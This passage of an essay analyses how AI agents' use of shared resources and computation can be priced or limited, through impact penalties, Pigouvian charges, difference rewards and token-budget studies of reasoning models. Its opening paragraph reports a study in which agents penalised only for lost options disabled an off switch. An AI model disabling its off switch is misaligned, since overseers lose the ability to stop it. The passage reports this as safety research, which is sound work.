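The designer could avoid penalising improvements by penalising the agent only for lost options. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a world where the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for lost options disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. But penalising any change also penalises desirable changes more, so the designer has to decide whether it would be worse to allow harmful changes or to discourage good ones.

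Automatic adjustment of λ also fails when waiting is harmful. Suppose the target is 5% bad outcomes, but doing nothing leads to a bad outcome 10% of the time. After enough bad outcomes, λ is so high that the agent only waits. The rate then stays at 10%, so λ keeps rising without changing what the agent does. Overman and Bayati's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that enough caution makes the agent safe.

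### Many agents, each with a small effect

A limit on each agent's effect on the world, like a cap on each firm's server time, doesn't limit their combined effect. A thousand agents that each take no more than 0.1% of a reservoir can together empty it.

Relative reachability makes this worse, because its penalty for each additional piece of damage can shrink as the damage mounts. Suppose states differ only in which vases are whole, and all states count equally. Breaking the first vase puts half the states out of reach and adds a penalty of 0.5. The second removes half of the remaining states and adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. If other agents have already broken nine vases, the next agent can break the tenth with almost no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this if the designer knew the right weights.

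The quantilizer's guarantee has a similar gap. Suppose each of the forty firms' vans by default takes the village street one time in four and the main road otherwise, and every van on the street delays each of the others there by a minute. By default, a van then causes the others about 2.4 minutes of delay on average. If one firm installs a quantilizer with *q* = 1/4, its van always takes the street, which is usually faster, and causes an average of 9.75 minutes of delay, four times the default, which the bound allows. But if all forty firms install one, each van causes 39 minutes, sixteen times the default. The proof doesn't cover this case because it compares one agent's choices in a fixed setting, and the other thirty-nine have changed the setting.

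One reply is to calculate the combined effect of all the agents and charge each for its share. A designer can do this for a fleet she controls if she knows how many copies of the planner will run. Separate firms don't know how many others are drawing on the reservoir, and each can gain by setting its own λ slightly lower than its neighbours do. A fixed price per litre at least doesn't fall as the reservoir empties, but total use still depends on how many agents find the water worth buying. To keep total use within what the reservoir can supply, someone must be able to measure the whole reservoir and change the price or the limit for everyone.

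## Setting the cost from outside the agent

The last of the five proposals is to set the cost from outside the agent. Its supporters argue that an agent's own calculations will never include the costs to other people, however good those calculations become, so someone else has to add them by charging for use, making a rule or giving the agent a different objective.

### Five pumps and one water table

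Suppose five farms draw on the same groundwater, each through an automatic pump controller. A unit of water is worth £12 to any farm. But each unit that anybody pumps lowers the water table and adds £1 to the cost of pumping every unit, for everybody. If the five together use *X* units a day, a farm that uses *x* of them earns

*x*(12 − *X*)

A controller that pumps slightly more earns 12 − *X* per unit on the extra water and loses *x* on the water it was already pumping, because that water now costs more to raise. It should stop when the gain equals the loss. When all five do this, each pumps 2 units and earns £4, so *X* is 10 and the joint gain is £20.

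A single manager of all five pumps would maximise *X*(12 − *X*). The maximum is at *X* = 6, where each farm uses 1.2 units and earns £7.20, and the joint gain is £36. This is the social optimum, the level of use that is best when everyone's gains and costs count.

Bounded rationality explains none of the missing £16. Each controller has the formula, predicts the other four correctly, uses no resources to compute and picks the amount that is best for its own farm, so better metareasoning or a faster chip would not improve its choice. Five crude controllers that somebody had set to 1.2 units each would earn far more. If one of them then started optimising for its own farm, it would pump 3.6 units and earn £12.96, and the other four would drop to £4.32 each.

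The controllers leave out the external cost. When total use is 10, pumping a little more costs the other farms £8 per extra unit, because they are pumping eight units between them. In general, the external cost per extra unit is *X* − *x*, the amount everybody else is using.

The more farms there are, the smaller the part of the damage that each one bears:

| Farms | Total use if each looks after itself | Joint gain | Charge per unit that would restore the optimum |
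|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | £36 | none |
| 2 | 8 | £32 | £3.00 |
| 5 | 10 | £20 | £4.80 |
| 10 | 10.9 | £11.90 | £5.40 |
| 100 | 11.9 | £1.41 | £5.94 |

With a hundred farms, water that could earn £36 a day earns almost nothing. Gordon (1954) made the same point about fisheries in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, arguing that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation reflects the fact that the sea's resources yield no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of using them. A surplus is possible, but competing users dissipate it when anyone may take what they like, as Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) summarise his model in *Draining the Energy Commons*.

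### Charging for the harm

The standard remedy goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan, 2021) credits him with observing that a tax equal to the marginal cost of use makes the socially efficient level of use an equilibrium. For the five farms, the right charge is £4.80 a unit, which is what a unit of pumping costs the other four farms at the optimum, when each uses 1.2 units. Facing this charge, each controller works out for itself that it should pump 1.2 units.

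The authority should remeasure the harm and adjust its charge repeatedly, rather than fix the charge at the harm it first finds. That harm is £8 a unit, and a fixed charge of £8 would reduce total use to 3.3 units and leave a joint gain of £28.90. With repeated adjustment, total use runs 10, 3.3, 7.8, 4.8, 6.8 and settles towards 6. This works even if the authority doesn't know that water is worth £12, so long as it can measure harm and the controllers respond as the model assumes. The charge doesn't have to be very precise either, since £3.60 or £6 still leaves a joint gain of £35.

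After paying the charge, each farm keeps £1.44 a day, compared with £4 before any intervention. The other £28.80 goes to the authority, so the farms have good reason to oppose the charge even though it makes the group as a whole better off. Sharing the revenue equally would bring each farm up to about £7. However, each farm would then get back a fifth of whatever it pays, so a controller that accounts for this will treat the charge as only £3.84, and total use will rise to 6.8. Raising the charge to £6 corrects for this.

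### The price of anarchy

Pigou's own example was two roads that join the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road's travel time, in hours, equals the fraction of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour with half the traffic and a full hour with all of it. The narrow road is never slower, so everybody takes it and every journey takes an hour. If half the drivers took the wide road instead, the average journey would take 45 minutes and nobody would be worse off.

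The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, shows that 4/3 is the highest possible ratio for any road network in which each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and each road's travel time is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic. If there are few enough drivers that each one noticeably affects the traffic, the worst case is 5/2. The ratio can be much lower in real examples, such as the forty parcel vans choosing between the main road and the village street, where it is 30 minutes to 27.5, or about 1.09.

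Selfish use can waste a lot. The bound of 4/3 relies on every driver having to make the journey, so there is always a large unavoidable cost to divide by. The farms' joint gain, however, is the difference between benefits and costs, which can shrink almost to nothing. The best joint gain is 1.8 times the selfish one with five farms and more than 25 times with a hundred.

A toll can correct the congestion on Pigou's road, as the charge corrected the overuse of groundwater. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, describe marginal cost pricing as charging each network user for the congestion they cause. When half the drivers are on the narrow road, each of them causes congestion worth half an hour, so with the toll, either road is equivalent to an hour's travel for a driver. Again, the drivers gain nothing until somebody spends the toll money on their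 behalf.

Giving selfish drivers a better option can even slow all of them down. Suppose there are two routes across a city, each with a narrow stretch and a wide stretch like Pigou's roads. One route has its narrow stretch first and the other has it last. Half the drivers take each route, and the trip takes an hour and a half. Then the council opens a short link that lets drivers use both narrow stretches. Everybody does, both stretches fill up, and the trip takes two hours. An old route would also take two hours, so nobody gains by switching back. Dietrich Braess described this effect, now called Braess's paradox, in 1968.

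A correct charge doesn't always lead to the best outcome. The five farms have only one equilibrium once they pay £4.80, but Babaioff and colleagues point out that a Pigouvian tax may create other equilibria besides the good one. Suppose ten firms could each gain £2 by delivering at night. The first van through the village wakes everybody, which does £20 of harm, and each further van adds £1. The best outcome is no vans, and this is an equilibrium because the first firm to send one would pay £20. But if all ten vans are running, removing one would reduce the harm by only £1. Each firm therefore pays £1, gains £2 and carries on, though together they gain £20 and do £29 of harm. Babaioff and colleagues show that the loss can be unboundedly large and that no tax structure keeps it bounded in the worst case, although they find one with a lower price of anarchy than Pigou's.

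### Rewriting the reward

A designer who owns all the agents doesn't need to collect money from them. She can change what they are trying to achieve. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a reward for this purpose, now usually called the difference reward. If *G* is the result for the whole group, agent *i* receives

*D*ᵢ = *G*(everyone) − *G*(everyone except *i*)

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls it the "wonderful life utility", because it is analogous to the change in the group's result if the agent had never existed. (In the film, an angel shows James Stewart his home town as it would have been without him.)

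For the pumps, *G* is *X*(12 − *X*). When each controller uses 2 units, the group makes £20. Remove one farm, leave the other four at 2 units each, and the group makes 8 × 4 = £32. So each controller's reward is minus £12, although its own farm is £4 in profit. A little algebra shows what has happened:

*D*ᵢ = *x*(12 − *X*) − *x*(*X* − *x*)

The first part is the farm's own earnings, and the second is the external cost, charged on every unit the farm uses at a rate equal to everybody else's use. The difference reward thus works as a corrective charge that adjusts as the others' use changes, whereas the authority's charge is fixed at £4.80. Each controller does best by bringing the total to 6, which again gives the joint gain of £36.

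It doesn't determine who gets the water, though. One controller pumping all 6 units while the other four pump nothing is also an equilibrium. Five separate farmers would mind that outcome, though a designer who owns all five farms might not.

The subtraction leaves the other agents' actions unchanged. If the fifth farm closed, the remaining four would actually pump 2.4 units each, but the designer doesn't have to predict that. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* describes this independence from the system's dynamics as a crucial strength.

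Rewarding every agent with *G*, the group's whole result, would give equally good incentives. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* gives a general form of the reward, the group's result minus some quantity. As long as the agent's own choice can't alter that quantity, the agent will rank its options just as the group would. But an agent can hardly learn from the whole result. Suppose the parcel firm has 100 depots, each with its own planner, and each depot's daily profit varies at random by about £100. One planner tries a new rule that is worth £10 a day. The firm's total varies by about £1,000 a day, so a planner rewarded with that total would need about 10,000 days to bring the random error in the average down to £10. If the depots don't affect one another, the difference reward cancels out the other 99 depots' profits, and the planner needs only about 100 days.

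*Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* shows that distributed programs can run into public-goods problems even when their designer gave them a single overall goal, because each program acts on local information that may be uncertain or late. The difference reward gives an agent the right incentive, but the agent still has to find out what the others are doing.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

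Most people know the problem from "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 paper by the biologist Garrett Hardin. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with everybody, so each herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin proposed "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" as the solution.

The theory predates Hardin's essay. Feeny et al. (1990) credit the economists Gordon and Anthony Scott with its first modern statement, and observe that Hardin mentions neither. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay widely influential but conceptually flawed. In his reading, Hardin blames free will in a world of limited capacity and so recommends coercive regulation, whereas the economists before him had analysed property rights. The diagnosis matters because someone who blames freedom for ruining the pasture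 will want an authority to restrict it, while someone who blames a lack of ownership will want to create property rights.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected to both camps' assumption that users can't change their situation. Fishermen, unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, are free to talk to each other. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies to see what users did. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how. In Nepal, where the team eventually had data on 229 irrigation systems, farmer-run systems tended to produce more rice and distribute water more evenly than government-run ones.

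*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* describes what the lasting arrangements had in common. The resource and its users have clear boundaries, and most people affected by the rules can help change them. Monitors are users themselves or answer at least partly to the users. Sanctions are graduated, so a first offence normally brings a small penalty and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones.

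Game theorists had expected cooperation to work differently, usually through a "grim trigger", in which everybody takes the agreed amount until somebody cheats, and then everybody takes what they like for ever. In theory, this would work for the five farms. Cheating once gains a controller £5.76 and then costs it £3.20 a day, so cheating isn't worthwhile if each day counts for at least 64% as much as the day before. Ostrom's team found no group of harvesters that used a grim trigger, which is unsurprising, since one mistake or one dishonest member would end the arrangement.

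Laboratory experiments isolate some of the causes. In groups of eight, each person divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. Theory predicted that selfish players would put a total of 64 tokens into the resource, when 36 would have been best for the group. Groups that could not talk put in even more than 64. Talking face to face raised joint returns a great deal, although nobody could enforce a promise. When players could not talk but could pay to fine one another, they overused the resource less, but the fines used up most of the gain. Groups that talked and then adopted their own system of fines reached 90% of the best possible return, after subtracting the cost of the fines.

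A rule imposed from outside can restrain overuse less well than discussion among the users. In field experiments in Colombia, villagers decided how much to harvest from a forest. Some villages discussed what to do. Others received a regulation that set the best level of use, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round, and people there harvested more than those in the villages that had talked. Such a low chance of inspection wouldn't deter a purely selfish agent unless the fine were large. If the five farms faced the same rate of inspection, the fine would have to be over £92 to deter a controller who could gain £5.76 by breaking a 1.2-unit limit.

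Ostrom's evidence refutes the claim that users are always trapped. It is weaker support for leaving resources to their users as a general policy, because groups that manage to organise themselves probably differ in other ways from groups that don't. Ostrom herself stressed that many groups have failed. The pessimistic theory also predicted people's behaviour fairly well when they didn't know each other and couldn't communicate.

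Part of the gap between the theory and the villages arises because the models leave out some of what villagers can do. Faysse (2005) reviewed the formal work and found that it kept to Hardin's setting, where agents can choose their actions but can't meet to design new rules. The five pump controllers in the example have the same limitation. Each can only output one number, so it can't complain, inspect a neighbour's meter or propose a limit. An artificial agent will have those abilities only if somebody builds them in.

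### Commons inside the computer

Computer scientists noticed early that their own systems contained commons. In *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, Turner (1993) argued that agents in a distributed AI system will face a tragedy of the commons when they use a shared resource near its capacity. More recently, Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found that language-model agents overloaded a shared supply more often than agents choosing at random would. Turner discussed several possible solutions, including conventions, privatisation of the resource, and Hardin's mutual coercion. He also expected that solutions tested on programs would help people understand fisheries and rainforests.

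The pumps illustrate each of his remedies. A designer can easily write a convention into all five controllers that each uses 1.2 units. But an owner can gain £5.76 a day by replacing the software, and the convention lasts only until one does. Privatisation works if the groundwater can be split into five separate basins. A unit pumped from a basin one-fifth the size lowers the water table there five times as much, so each farm earns *x*(12 − 5*x*), bears all the damage it does and chooses 1.2 units without being told to. Server memory is fairly easy to divide this way, but a river or the atmosphere isn't. Coercion needs meters, fines and somebody to run them.

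A market is another way to create ownership. In 1992 Carl Waldspurger, Tad Hogg, Bernardo Huberman and colleagues described Spawn, a system in which programs bought time on idle workstations through second-price auctions. In these auctions, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can't do better than to bid what the time is worth to it, because its bid determines only whether it wins, not what it pays.

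Bidding can supply the price missing from an earlier example. Finishing a calculation was worth £1 to the parcel firm, the server time cost 70p, and another customer would lose 50p by waiting. Suppose the two bid for the right to go first, on top of the 70p for server time. The firm will offer up to 30p and the other customer up to 50p. The other customer wins and pays 30p. This equals the firm's loss from giving way, so the customer bears the external cost without anyone having to calculate it or know both figures.

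The market requires each program to calculate what a minute of computing is worth to it, which itself takes computation. Somebody also has to decide how much money each program starts with. A trivial job with a large budget can outbid an urgent one with a small budget.

### What somebody has to know

Each remedy moves the burden of knowledge to a different place.

| Remedy | What somebody must know or control | What it leaves unsettled |
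|---|---|---|
| A charge per unit | Each agent's use, and the harm to others at the best level of use | Who receives the money |
| A limit for each agent | Each agent's use, the best total and the number of agents | What happens when more agents arrive |
| A difference reward | The group's result with and without each agent, and every agent's objective | How the agents divide the resource |
| An auction | How much there is to sell | The starting budgets |
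| The users' own rules | What the other users are taking | Whether the users will reach an agreement |

Adding agents is a good test of a charge or a limit, because programs are easy to copy. If five more farms sink wells and the authority keeps its charge at £4.80, total use rises only from 6 to about 6.5 units and the joint gain falls to £35.70. If the authority had instead limited each farm to 1.2 units, the limit would have no effect, because ten selfish controllers would use only 1.09 units each, and the joint gain would fall to £11.90. A limit on total use would still have worked, but whether a price or a fixed total is safer when the authority is unsure of the costs is a separate question.

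A difference reward requires more of the authority than a charge does. The authority can charge a controller without knowing how it works, but changing the controller's reward requires access to its program, which a rival firm is unlikely to grant. The authority must also compute *G* for a state of affairs that never happened. This takes one line of arithmetic for five pumps, but for a city's traffic it takes a model of the city, and the agents will pursue any outcomes that the model overvalues.

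All of these remedies also depend on someone having correctly decided who counts as part of the group. Suppose each unit of pumping also does £6 of damage to a village downstream by drying up its stream. At 6 units a day the farms gain £36 and the village loses £36, so there is no net gain. The best total is now 3 units, which leaves a combined gain of £9, and the right charge is £8.40 a unit. A difference reward that counts only farm income will still lead to 6 units of pumping. So will an auction in which only farmers bid, if the authority offers 6 units for sale. Even if the farmers met every month, watched one another's meters, punished cheats fairly and held the total at 6 for decades, the village would still lose £36 a day unless it had a say in the rules.

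## Can an agent judge what its own thinking is worth?

Charging an agent for computing improves its choices only if it can tell which computations are worth the money. People who want to price each computation assume that the agent can do this, at least roughly. Those who prefer fixed rules, or budgets set by the designer, doubt that it can, or doubt that the benefits of judging justify the computing it takes.

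Language models offer a direct test. A "reasoning" model works through a problem in text before it answers, and it can stop at any point. Researchers measure this work in reasoning tokens, the units of text (a short word or part of a longer one) that the model generates before its answer. A token budget caps how many it may generate. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "overthinking" to mean that a model keeps reasoning after the expected benefit has fallen below the cost. A model underthinks when it stops while more reasoning would still be worthwhile.

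Most tests give a model one question at a time, so the tokens it saves have no other use. If a test has one token budget for all its questions, the model can use the tokens it saves on one question to work on another.

### An exam with one token budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models maths exams of this kind. Five were open-weight models that they ran themselves: two small DeepSeek-R1 models and three Qwen3 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

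Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 questions. The model could see all the questions and their point values from the start, and the researchers prompted it to maximise its total score within one budget of reasoning tokens. It could take the questions in any order, skip some or come back to them. A longer exam left fewer tokens per question. After the reasoning, the researchers asked for the final answers in a separate step that didn't count towards the budget.

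The researchers used 50 sets of questions for each length, and gave the same sets again with different orders and point values. They counted the tokens between a question's label and the next label as used on that question. They then ranked the questions by tokens used and compared this ranking with the rankings by position, difficulty and points. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

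| Tokens per question compared with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The figures for position and difficulty come from exams in which every question was worth the same, and each controls for the other. The figures for point value come from exams in which questions had random values between 1 and 15.

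The models mostly worked through the exam from top to bottom. The correlation between a question's position and the order in which the model worked on it was close to 0.7 at every exam length. On long exams, the models ran out of tokens well before the end. The five open-weight models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in five-question exams, but only 40% in twenty-question exams. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on an average of 4.5 questions out of ten and 4.7 out of twenty.

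The models spent more tokens on harder questions, but less reliably as the budget tightened. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty after starting a question and don't plan for it. That is plausible, but part of the decline may be due to models running out of tokens before they reach some hard questions, which then get none.

### Did the models pick the wrong questions?

Working in order is fine if every question offers the same number of points per token. To find out whether it lost points here, Fan and colleagues treated the exam as a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items that fits. The token budget is the size of the bag, and each question is an item whose value is its points and whose size is the number of tokens needed to answer it.

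Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens left and three questions to answer. The first is worth 12 points and takes 6,000 tokens, the second is worth 9 and takes 3,000, and the third is worth 5 and takes 1,000. If the model works in order, it earns 12 points, but if it starts with the question that gives the most points per token, it answers the last two, earns 14 points and has 2,000 tokens left.

The researchers estimated how many tokens each question took by having the model try it alone, with a limit of 40,960. They then divided the question's points by the tokens used, or gave it zero if the answer was wrong. They compared the questions each model worked on in the exam with the same number of questions that scored highest on this measure. In ten-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first, the two sets overlapped by 59%, the same as if the model had chosen at random.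 The questions the model worked on overlapped more, by 76%, with the earliest questions in the exam. About a third of all tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong when trying them alone.

Even one attempt at a question gives only a rough estimate of how much thinking it takes, and the models had no attempts to go on, so we shouldn't expect a perfect match. But the point values were printed beside the questions, and a model that used them should have done better than chance.

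The order of the questions lowered scores most when the hardest came first and were worth least. Both DeepSeek-V4 models still tended to start at the top, and they scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easiest came first. Most of the weaker models' scores fell little or not at all. Qwen3-32B tended to work from the bottom up, but this didn't noticeably improve its score.

Asking the open-weight models to plan and allocate their budget wisely raised the share of a twenty-question exam they worked on from 40% to 54%. But they followed the printed order almost as closely as before, and the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Telling them they could skip questions increased coverage by less, and suggesting they recheck their answers didn't increase it at all.

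Fan and colleagues found the same patterns when four of the models had to predict the output of short Python functions. The models attempted the questions in almost exactly the printed order, and the points barely affected their effort.

For a designer choosing between a model's own judgement and a fixed rule, the most useful comparison is with an equal split, in which the model answers each question separately with the same share of the tokens. On five-question exams, the models scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher when they divided the budget themselves than with an equal split. They scored 0.4 points lower with ten questions and 5 points lower with twenty, where all seven models did worse. Poor rationing may not explain the whole gap, because answering separately also removes the distraction of the other questions. Even so, if the parcel firm's planner had twenty rounds to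 work out by eight o'clock and behaved like these models, the firm should give it a fixed time for each round.

### Training a model to ration

The exam models had no training in dividing a budget. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained one to do it. They also start from a knapsack problem, but add three complications. For each problem the model chooses one level of effort, which may be none. It learns the cost and the reward only by trying. And it must answer in the printed order without going back. If *r*ᵢ is the reward from problem *i*, *c*ᵢ the tokens it uses and *B* the budget, the model should

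maximise E[Σ *r*ᵢ], with Σ *c*ᵢ ≤ *B*

So the model has to weigh every early attempt against all the problems still to come.

Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in two stages. In the first, it learned to write a label before each solution, either predicting the solution's length (fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or marking the problem as one to skip. The training examples were the model's own correct solutions, labelled with their actual lengths, and problems it had failed on every attempt, labelled "skip".

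The second stage was reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The model took tests of three problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and earned a point for each problem only if its answer was right and fell in the length band it had predicted.

Each exam paper in the final tests had a school-level problem, a harder competition problem and an even harder one from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table gives the average number of correct answers out of three when the AIME problem came first.

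| Model | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no extra training | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Same model, asked to predict its costs first | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Same model, after the first stage | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Same model, after both stages | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.07 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion parameters) | 0.87 | 0.49 |

At 512 tokens, the trained model beat a model more than 400 times its size. Simply asking the small model to predict its resource use helped little, much like the planning prompts in the exam.

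But rationing probably accounts for less than half of the improvement. When the easiest problem came first, so that a model could do well by starting at the top, training still raised the score from 0.72 to 1.15 with 1,024 tokens and from 0.55 to 1.08 with 512. These gains are about two-thirds the size of those with the AIME problem first. With 4,096 tokens, when it had little need to ration, the trained model got 38% of answers right, up from 21% before training. It had evidently learned to solve problems better or to write shorter solutions.

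The clearest sign that the trained model rations its tokens is that its score drops less when the problems come in a bad order. With 512 tokens, putting the hardest problem first instead of the easiest lowered the original model's score by 73%, and the trained model's by only 14%.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a version without the labels predicting each solution's length, rewarding only correct answers. It did slightly better at the 1,024 tokens used in training, with 1.19 correct answers, but worse at 512, with 0.68. So predicting length seems to help mainly when the budget is tighter than in training. The predictions matched the actual lengths 87% to 92% of the time, but this overstates how well the model can predict, because it writes the solution after the label and can adjust its length to match.

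Every problem in the main tests was worth one point, so those tests don't show that the trained model would favour higher-value questions, which is what the exam models were worst at.

### Giving the judgement to a second model

Wen and colleagues leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a separate 4-billion-parameter controller to supervise it. At certain paragraph breaks, the controller reads the reasoning so far and chooses whether the model should continue, be more concise, skip inessential steps or conclude.

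A wrong answer earns the controller −1, however long the reasoning was. A correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being shorter than the other correct attempts at the same problem. If three correct attempts took 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, they earn 1.5, 1.375 and 1. Suppose the controller can either stop the reasoner at 2,000 tokens or let it run to 6,000 and be sure of a correct answer. Stopping is better if the risk of error is below 20%, because its expected reward is then higher than the 1 earned by continuing.

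The controller raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's average accuracy on four sets of maths and science problems from 53% to 59%, with 47% fewer tokens. It also worked with models that were not used in its training. Qwen3-14B improved from 71% to 74% with 54% fewer tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model stayed at 62% with 46% fewer. These models had been overthinking, since they answered at least as accurately with about half the reasoning.

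Much larger models did worse as controllers when Wen and colleagues prompted them to do the same job. GPT-5.6-Luna cut the 7-billion-parameter model's text by 54% to 78%, but accuracy fell on all four sets of maths problems, in one case from 74% to 53%. Qwen-3.8-Flash more than doubled the length of the text on one set and also lowered accuracy. The comparison favours the trained controller, which was trained on this same reasoner. Still, being good at solving problems evidently doesn't make a model good at judging when another model should stop.

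The controller itself needed the training. On the hardest problems in one set, it let the reasoner continue undisturbed at fewer than 1% of its decisions before training and at 77% afterwards.

The reward counts only the reasoner's tokens, not the computing the controller uses to read and decide. However, Wen and colleagues report that answers arrive sooner overall when both set-ups have equal GPU memory, which suggests that the controller's overhead is smaller than the saving.

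The designer still has to decide how much each token counts against the reward. If the maximum bonus for brevity rises from 0.5 to 1, stopping early in the example increases the expected reward whenever the risk of error is below one third. When Wen and colleagues made that change, the reasoning became shorter, but accuracy on AIME problems fell from 57% to 31%, below the 50% that the reasoner achieved without a controller.

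### Overspending on simple tasks

An agent that edits files or uses other software can waste effort looking things up as well as reasoning. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes an agent that has to replace one icon on a home page it has edited many times. It spends several minutes reading the icon library and checking the site's structure before it changes two lines.

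They measure such waste by comparing what the agent used with the least that would have done the job:

(actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

A result of 4 means the agent used five times the resources it needed. Yin and Feng simulated 121 code edits so that they would know the minimum exactly. Hand-written policies carried out the edits, with no language model involved. Yin and Feng combined time, tokens, tool uses and files read into a single measure of resource use.

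A policy that read every file before acting averaged 12.9, scoring 22.1 on the simplest edits and 5.4 on the most complex. Yin and Feng acknowledge that this contrast is partly arithmetic, because reading everything takes about the same amount of work each time, while the minimum needed rises with the task's complexity.

Their alternative estimates how much of the code a task involves, tries the smallest edit that might work, and looks further only if a check fails. It completed all 121 edits and cost 85% less than reading everything. It also cost 16% less than a policy that adjusted its search to what it found, although that policy cost less on the most complex edits.

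The policy worked even with poor estimates. When Yin and Feng reworded the instructions, it underestimated 33% of the tasks instead of 15%, but it still completed every task and its cost rose by only 9%. When it couldn't look further after a failed check, it completed only 85%, even with the original wording. An agent that judges difficulty poorly can therefore still be economical if a reliable check that uses few resources catches its mistakes. This is satisficing, with passing the check as the aspiration level, and it doesn't help with work the agent can't check.

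Yin and Feng also tested three prompts on a real language model, GPT-4o, running each prompt three times on each of five edits to a real software library. Even when told to read everything first, GPT-4o opened fewer than four of the ten files on average. The prompt to estimate first used 18% fewer tokens than the prompt to read everything, but only 4% fewer than an ordinary prompt, and on some edits it used more. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and fifteen runs per prompt are too few to show whether such small differences are due to chance. The waste in the simulation was much greater than any seen with GPT-4o.

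### Better control that uses more

Judging what computation is worth should sometimes lead an agent to compute more. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose controller reviews the work so far, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and sends the chosen job to other copies of the model. The comparison agent could call the same copies, but it chose each step in a single call, using the full history. Both agents were allowed the same number of model calls, and the controller's own calls counted towards that limit.

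At the largest allowance, the agent with the elaborate controller scored higher with all three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on all four benchmarks. Some of the differences were small, and one benchmark had only thirty problems. The largest allowance was 1,200 calls, on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code it can't read. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes.

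| Model and type of control | Allowance of 400 calls | Allowance of 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single-call control | about 64% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5, elaborate control | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| Opus 4.8, single-call control | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| Opus 4.8, elaborate control | 56.6% | 67.2% |

At 400 calls, the benefit of the elaborate control didn't outweigh its overhead with either model. At 1,200 it did, but partly because the control kept the agent working. With GPT-5.5, the single-call agent stopped after about 216 calls, or 18% of its allowance. The agent with elaborate control used at least 89% with every model, so it made about five times as many calls to gain 7.8 percentage points. If each point were worth £1 to the owner, the extra calls would be worthwhile only if they cost less than a penny each, even ignoring any delay to other users of the server.

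Extra calls weren't the only reason for the gain. With Opus 4.8, the single-call agent roughly doubled its use as the allowance grew, but its score rose by less than three points. Dahal and colleagues found that the elaborate control built on earlier work more often. It could also judge finished work better. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's stated confidence was higher for the correct proof 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdict favoured the correct proof 88% of the time. The gap was smaller with the other two models. On chess problems, the extra checking seems to have done harm by casting doubt on answers that were already right.

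Recognising a good proof is easier than predicting whether another hour of work will produce one, and an agent needs that kind of prediction to judge the value of more computation. Dahal and colleagues asked the controller to estimate roughly what each step was worth, but didn't measure how accurate those estimates were. They also changed several parts of the agent at once, so the gain may have come more from better notes than from better estimates.

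### What would settle it

These studies gave the exam only to small open models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, not to the strongest models of October 2026. Newer systems may ration better. Dahal and colleagues tested leading models from earlier in 2026, but each run had only one task, so the agent never had to give up on one task for the sake of another.

A decisive experiment would give current models a queue of tasks with different visible values, in random order, and subtract a penalty from their score for every token, including those used to judge how much thinking a task is worth. The penalty would vary between runs. The experiment would compare the models' scores with those from splitting tokens equally between tasks, and from a simple rule that ranks tasks by value and by the average number of tokens similar tasks took in the past. An agent that can judge what its thinking is worth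 should shift tokens towards the valuable tasks and use fewer in total as the penalty rises.

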